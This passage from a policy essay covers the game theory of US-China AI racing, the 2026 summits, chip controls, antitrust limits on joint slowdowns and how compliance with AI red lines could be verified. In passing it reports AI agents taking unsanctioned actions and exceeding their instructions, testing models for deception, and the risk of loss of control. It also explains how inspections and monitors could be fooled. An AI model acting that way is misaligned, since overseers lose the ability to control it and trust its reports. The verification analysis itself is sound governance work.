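Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, on average, which exceeds the 4p from restraint for any p. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, although both would have got 4 if they had shown restraint.

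More trust can solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. To escape the dilemma, the two sides have to change the payoffs. For example, if a government that broke an agreement had a 50 percent chance of getting caught and incurring a penalty of 4, its average payoff from racing alone would drop from 5 to 3, and the dilemma would become a stag hunt.

The two governments may also see different payoffs. If one thinks racing alone is worth 5 and the other thinks it is worth 3, the first will race. The second knows this, so it will race too.

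### What makes restraint easier or harder

Restraint is easier to sustain when the governments face the same choice every year. Suppose each gives up on restraint for good once it catches the other racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that cheats gains 1 for each year it goes undetected (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every year afterwards (2 instead of 4). If it values each year 70 percent as much as the one before, it does better by showing restraint as long as its rival would detect cheating within three years, but not if detection would take four.

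This reasoning fails if a few years' lead would settle the contest permanently, because the side that fell behind could no longer retaliate. A government that expects AI to improve gradually can still wait and respond, while one that expects recursive self-improvement to bring very rapid gains in capability may think it has only one chance to act.

The number of competitors matters too. With one rival, the stag hunt requires a two-thirds chance that the rival will hold back. With five independent rivals, any of whom could spoil the outcome by racing, each must be about 92 percent likely to hold back for there to be a two-thirds chance that all five do.

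*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Extra teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. That result concerns knowledge of rivals' progress, whereas trust in the stag hunt depends on knowing whether they are keeping to the limit. Ideally, each side would show that it is keeping to the limit without revealing how far it has progressed.

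*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, share in its benefits, gain little by defecting, and lose little when someone else defects. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for restraint against a racer from 0 to 1 reduces the required trust from two thirds to one half.

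Nobody has measured these payoffs for real governments or companies. The models can show which factors matter, but not how likely a race is.

### The summits of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At the May meeting in Beijing, they discussed AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, the first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

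#### Washington, September

The United States and China agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The presidents also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

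ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official announcements, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council promised it "in November 2026" and called the subject AI, although the White House had reported that both sides would use the new name. The name could matter in a crisis, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and an AI incident can be serious without such a system.

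A larger gap is that the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That standard is loose enough that Washington could have treated the July break-in at Hugging Face as a private matter between companies and told Beijing nothing. It is also unclear what each side would have to disclose when it used the channel.

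US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the work on the channel, said in a November speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither purpose requires either country to restrain its developers, but both could be useful. Preventing misunderstandings might stop a government from retaliating over an accident it mistook for an attack, and shared test methods would make a later limit easier to define.

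#### Shenzhen, November

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should have "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump acknowledged in a television interview that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

Bessent reported a more specific understanding about war that goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said both that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that no "major" military operation should begin without a person. The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing even one target alone, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the offensive.

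Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" might mean that an officer examines the evidence or merely clicks a button. Xi's public remarks were more general. He asked the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

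Bessent argued that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding. In game terms, he was claiming that neither side would gain much by letting AI start a war on its own. That is plausible, since each government wants to control its own forces whatever the other does. It is less plausible that neither side would gain much by developing AI faster. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and an official who believes that is likely to see the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

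#### Chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published a rule on AI chips. The department already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them by renting time in data centres abroad. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule was meant to close this loophole. Data centres must now check who owns and controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to supply advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

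Presidents Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen but left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is still the H200, from the company's second tier.

Chip controls could help or hinder an agreement. If they keep China well behind, the United States would risk less by slowing down. But they also give China a reason to think that the United States wants to win the race, not limit it. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. Bessent's remarks partly support this claim. He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If it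 catches up, the United States will no longer be able to trade looser controls for a limit on AI.

Rivals can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles while both were building new ones. But those limits covered particular weapons that each side could count, while "minimum guardrails" for AI are not yet specific enough for rivals to exchange concessions over them.

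### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration objects to slowing American companies and to letting an international body supervise them. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Later that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets as some openness to setting boundaries.

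Trump's tone softened during the autumn. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on the day he agreed to minimum guardrails with Xi, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

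The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means a few understandings between governments and "regulation" means rules that an outside body can enforce. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made roughly this distinction in September when he supported dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. It could therefore accept a bilateral red line, though probably not one with independent inspectors.

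China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo also called for a "fair and equitable" system. For Beijing, that includes a right for every country to develop AI, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls.

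These aims also suit China's interests. China has many supporters among developing countries at the UN, and at its annual AI conference in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, Asia Times reports. American officials can therefore suspect Beijing of using safety to constrain the leader in AI, and Chinese officials can suspect Washington of using it to justify export controls. Both suspicions reduce the trust that the two countries need to cooperate, even in a stag hunt.

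Still, neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a specific limit on its own frontier models. If China offered to stop at a defined capability provided the United States did the same, the American response would help show whether Washington objects to global institutions or to any limit at all. China's response to a similar American offer would reveal as much about Beijing's position.

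### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies in a race could in principle sign a contract to slow down together, which would remove the fear that a competitor would carry on. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

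A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts could reject a similar argument from AI developers who agreed to delay their next models.

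A company may legally pause on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Competitors may generally lobby for a law that would slow them all, and they can share some safety information if they avoid subjects such as prices and release plans. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, exists to share such information.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work does not have to wait for one. Both have a point, because developers can compare tests and report attacks without a waiver, but an agreement on how fast to train new models would be much harder to defend under antitrust law.

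On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public support for the same policy is weak evidence of an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make company lawyers more cautious about what executives discuss.

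In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects experts' answers to a question about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An exemption from competition law that lets AI companies discuss safety could be misused. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Their engineers' meetings had some legitimate technical purposes, but the companies also used them to keep a better product from customers. AI companies could likewise agree to do less testing, or to delay a feature that only one of them found difficult.

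Even if the Justice Department tells companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers can still sue. An American waiver also would not bind regulators in Europe or China, and a slowdown that left out Chinese developers would do little to reassure American ones.

A law that required every developer to meet the same limit would avoid most of this. Companies wouldn't need to agree with one another, and voters could hold legislators to account for the effect on consumers. This is better than a broad exemption, but it returns the problem to governments, which are also racing one another.

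### How might agreement come?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises three views of what is realistic. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, expect serious coordination only after a crisis. Hodes expects common practice to develop first, and the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers have little chance of restraining frontier developers.

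#### After a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House see three obstacles to meaningful coordination: private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. They think coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

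The Chernobyl disaster fits this account well. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report certain nuclear accidents. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. The convention defines a reportable accident partly by its possible effects across a border, and the United States and China could do the same for their incident channel.

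Other evidence is less favourable to Chatham House's argument. States banned blinding lasers without waiting for a crisis, although they gave up little. The AI incidents of July 2026 crossed borders, but governments responded with voluntary texts. The mapping notes that Britain's AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten test runs. Chatham House could answer that none of these events was serious enough, but without a definition of a crisis, that answer could explain any failure to agree.

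A crisis might also make agreement harder. If an AI system in one country damaged a rival's power grid, the rival might conclude that it needed more powerful AI. In the game, a shared disaster would reduce the payoff from racing, but an apparent attack could increase it. If the crisis were an irreversible loss of control, a treaty negotiated afterward would come too late. Governments could at least draft a treaty in advance, which the negotiators after Chernobyl probably wished they had done.

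#### Through practice

Hodes agrees that the obstacles are structural but considers "convergence through practice" the most realistic path. Voluntary commitments would gradually lead to shared assessments and compatible standards. Once the market expected these, they would work much like regulation. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a model that lacked a recognised safety test, and an insurer might charge more to cover such a model.

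The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 supports this, as does Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China. But companies have also converged on exceptions that let them continue if their competitors do. Customers may pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or make costly mistakes. They have much less reason to pay for a developer to stop research that might endanger everyone, because its competitors' customers would get the same protection.

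Convergence through practice therefore seems plausible for tests and incident reports but doubtful for halts. Practice can build the trust that rivals need to cooperate in a stag hunt, but it can't remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

#### Through middle powers

Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce its AI Act against frontier developers, and argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic laws were always of marginal use and are now counterproductive. He wants these countries to focus on how people deploy AI.

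The November chip rule shows the imbalance. Brazil is legislating on AI ahead of several G7 members, according to the mapping, but the United States could decide by itself to require a licence for chips sent there.

Leicht's argument goes too far if it means that middle powers have no influence. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion, and losing the European market could cost the company more. These possible losses change a company's incentives even if they do not change the US government's. It is unclear whether the EU would use these powers if the United States threatened retaliation, but its expected investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI should provide some evidence.

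Governing deployment would also leave a serious gap. It would cover a hospital's or a bank's use of AI but not a developer's use of its own unreleased model to build the next one, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The mapping is more moderate than Leicht. It accepts that middle powers alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but argues that they can build the institutions and procedures such treaties would need, and close gaps in their own laws, without waiting for a treaty. For instance, testing bodies in several countries would give the United States and China neutral organizations to turn to if they ever agreed on a limit.

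### Could limits come too early?

All three accounts assume that more agreement would be better. Critics of early limits doubt this, partly because rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. If an outside safety review cost $5 million, for example, that would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. A leading company that asks for such reviews may be sincere about the danger and still benefit from having fewer competitors.

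Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers from most duties, as California did. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, particularly a specialised one.

Delay can also deprive people of medicines, cheaper services and better tools. The subscribers who sued in September made a version of this argument, that customers lose when developers slow down together. The argument is stronger against a general halt than against a narrow ban. A ban on helping people make pathogens, for example, would prevent some useful biology research but leave nearly all other uses alone.

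*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, models a race to develop AI. In the model, if a developer can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. Regulation can help in that case, but only at some levels of risk. If the race is long, society does better under some conditions when developers take more risks. The model is highly simplified, but it is a reason to doubt both universal restraint and universal freedom.

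A limit on capability can also lock in the current ranking of competitors, which makes agreement between the United States and China particularly difficult. If both stopped advancing their AI today, the country with the better models would keep its advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might resent a freeze on frontier AI for the same reason, especially while American chip controls remained in place. A ban on letting AI start a military attack is easier to accept, because it does not depend on which country is ahead.

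## How could anyone check that a red line is being kept?

The United States and China could promise fairly easily that AI will never start an attack by itself, but neither could currently confirm that the other was keeping the promise. Limits on large training runs are easier to check, because each run needs a building full of specialised chips, which outsiders can look for. Testers can't check a model's capabilities without access to the model. Deployment is easy to see when a company sells a model to the public, but not when it runs thousands of copies internally. How people use a model is often the hardest thing to check, because the records belong to whoever operates it, and someone who runs a downloaded copy may keep none.

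### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation it does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so a run at the threshold takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a developer needs about 32,000 chips.

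Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A project of that size appears in chip makers' sales records, applications for grid connections and satellite images. The developer could use 1,000 chips to attract less attention, but the run would take about eight years.

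Finding the data centre does not reveal what its chips are being used for, since the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions. Three trends also weaken the method.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 1,200 in three. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would make it apply to more companies and universities.

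A developer could also split the run between 32 sites, each with 1,000 chips and using only about 1.4 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange updates over long distances, which slows training, though researchers have found ways to exchange them less often. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents, but that run was more than a thousand times smaller than this one. Somebody would still have to buy 32,000 chips, so tracking chips from the factory should work better here than looking for large buildings.

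The most serious gap is still small or fine-tuned models, which can be dangerous without ever coming near the threshold.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for checking large AI projects, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has described its declared work accurately and has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

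Security features built into AI chips could record what each chip has run, and inspectors would compare that record with the state's declaration. This could eventually give the most exact evidence. But a state that helps make the chips might hide a flaw in them, and an owner might tamper with them. Some versions of these features are already common as protection against hackers, but they are not yet secure enough to stop a determined government, and older chips might need replacing.

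Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that analysts can check whether the traffic matches the declared job. Someone could try to cheat by disguising one job as another. Engineers could fit some taps to existing chips, but researchers still have to design suitable devices and a reliable way to analyse the data.

Inspectors use analog sensors, which measure physical signs such as power use, to estimate how much computation a data centre did, and they compare the estimate with the declared total. They also rerun samples of the declared work to check the claimed results. If the power readings imply 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the declared jobs add up to 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> are unexplained. A state could cover the gap with fake jobs or by pretending that its chips are inefficient. Even a 10 percent error in the estimate would leave room to hide 10<sup>25</sup>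 operations. The sensors are fairly simple, but nobody has solved how to detect work designed to fool them.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology, would let staff report violations confidentially. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. Automating AI research could therefore make cheating easier to hide, since fewer people would need to know.

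Even a large workforce can keep a secret for years. Western governments got their first detailed inside account of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, about fifteen years after it began.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. This is possible now but fails against people who lie well. Baker and colleagues mention improved lie detection but warn that governments could abuse it. Finally, intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and hack. They already do this without anyone's consent, but rivals can hide from the agencies, and a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source.

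Baker and colleagues conclude that the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, while a state could probably get around the technical ones until research advances. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but few of those answers have been tested against a capable opponent.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

One version of these technical checks has its own research programme. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It would let other parties verify claims about the chip's behaviour, for example that the chip had not taken part in a forbidden training run. It could also enforce a rule by blocking a job, and disable the device if someone tried to open it.

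Rival states would have to trust the guarantee processor. Commercial security chips are a quick starting point, but they were designed to withstand lower-stakes attacks. The states could instead design a new processor together and make engineers justify every choice, so that nobody could slip in a subtle weakness. If they trusted each other too little to do that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5 percent to 10 percent. If the overhead is a share of the chips' price, duplication would add $50 million to a $1 billion cluster.

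Inspectors would also need to monitor factories. Suppose they take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat has altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If the cheat has altered all 32,000 in the example above, they are almost certain to examine one. But if the cheat has altered only one, the chance is 0.1 percent, and that device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than for preventing the theft of a model.

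The physical enclosure probably needs the most research, because engineers cannot prove mathematically that a seal is tamper-proof the way they sometimes can for software. States would also have to register the many powerful chips already sold without guarantees, or a cheat could collect enough of them for a secret data centre.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the last days before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers often got limited access and little time. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days.

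Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch some dangers. The July break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators embedded in a company can watch training, question staff and check whether monitoring software covers internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an early attempt to assess the risks from internal AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

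On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier AI companies. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and also Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a "normal technology", so support for outside scrutiny extends beyond people who fear an AI takeover. They set five conditions:

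- Evaluators are independent. No AI company owns them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods and findings, subject only to short-term redactions for reasons such as security and privacy, and can speak directly to the board.
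- Companies do not retaliate against critical evaluators, whose funding continues even if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from customers' sensitive data.

The arrangements that followed meet these conditions to different degrees. The terms for METR are in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The terms for the other two are in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

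| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; it must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
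| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for recursive self-improvement. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get those findings, but its review cannot replace public scrutiny. All three evaluators can at least say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

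Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share personnel, backers and links to the industry. The chief executive of one, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. None of this shows that the evaluators' findings are wrong, and most experts in such a young field have worked for an interested party. But evaluators with the same background may miss the same things, so four of them may provide less reassurance than four with different backgrounds. A public body that collected a fee from developers and chose the evaluators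 would remove at least the financial conflict.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord in September. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make it harder for a company to behave well only while an auditor was present.

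Incident reports can show that a company has crossed a line, but only afterwards, and only if the company noticed. From late August to mid-October 2026, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). In October the US government's AI task force told companies to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reports are more useful when evaluators or whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out.

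### Who would inspect?

The Chinese government has little reason to rely on American evaluators inside American companies, though they may reassure the American public. An agreement between rivals therefore needs inspectors whom both sides accept.

Some campaigners want a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty states suggested exploring an institution that could enable verification. The IAEA's inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material, and its board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could inspect declared data centres. It would also give smaller states access to findings they could not produce themselves. But nuclear inspectors can measure whether material is missing, and that method would not work for AI models, because someone can copy a model and leave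 the original in place. The United States and China could also each veto any response by the Security Council.

Aarne and Petrie propose a more technical body that would approve the design of guarantee processors, oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to matter. National intelligence agencies would search for violations and report them to this body. The body would have to make fewer judgements about AI risk, but it would depend on hardware that is not ready.

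The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would run the inspections. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the run in the example above, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, so the treaty would forbid even new models trained with that much computation.

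No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level. A small group could therefore secretly break the monitoring rule but would struggle to break the ban.

The treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would weaken these limits. Inspectors would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is the hardest part to check because scientists can develop a new idea without a data centre, and checking it would give governments a reason to monitor them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might gain some opportunities.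 They think the plan would have worked technically if states had adopted it in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist.

### Secrecy and breaches

Inspectors who can examine a rival's best model might steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides physically guard, so that ideally only the verdict would leave the cluster. They also worry about devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, because whoever controls the devices could shut down a rival's data centres. They propose requiring several parties to approve any such action.

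A state can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a breach, and also treat it as a sign that the state has something to hide. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and export controls as responses, and would have the coalition disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Disrupting a project could start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent.

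The speed of a response matters as much as its severity. The training run in the example takes 90 days, so a six-month argument over access would end after the model was finished and copied. An agreement would therefore need an automatic response, such as stopping chip deliveries to a site while the parties argue.

No response can recall an open-weight model, so any limit on such models has to apply before publication.

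### Which red lines can outsiders check today?

| Red line | Checkable now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No sale of image generators that readily produce sexual deepfakes | Mostly | Anyone can test a product on the market |
| No frontier model without a working shutdown mechanism | Yes, with access | Inspectors can order a drill |
| No release of a model that fails an agreed weapons or hacking test | Partly | Testers need access, and tests can miss abilities |
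| No training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Partly | Outsiders can find most large sites but cannot confirm what the chips are doing |
| No fully automated AI research | Barely | It happens inside companies, and there is no agreed measure |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Rarely | The same drone can attack with or without approval, depending on its software |
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | No | States will not open their command systems |

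Verification matters more when a party has more to gain by cheating. The promise about nuclear launches may hold without inspectors, but rivals are unlikely to accept a limit on automated AI research without a way to check it.
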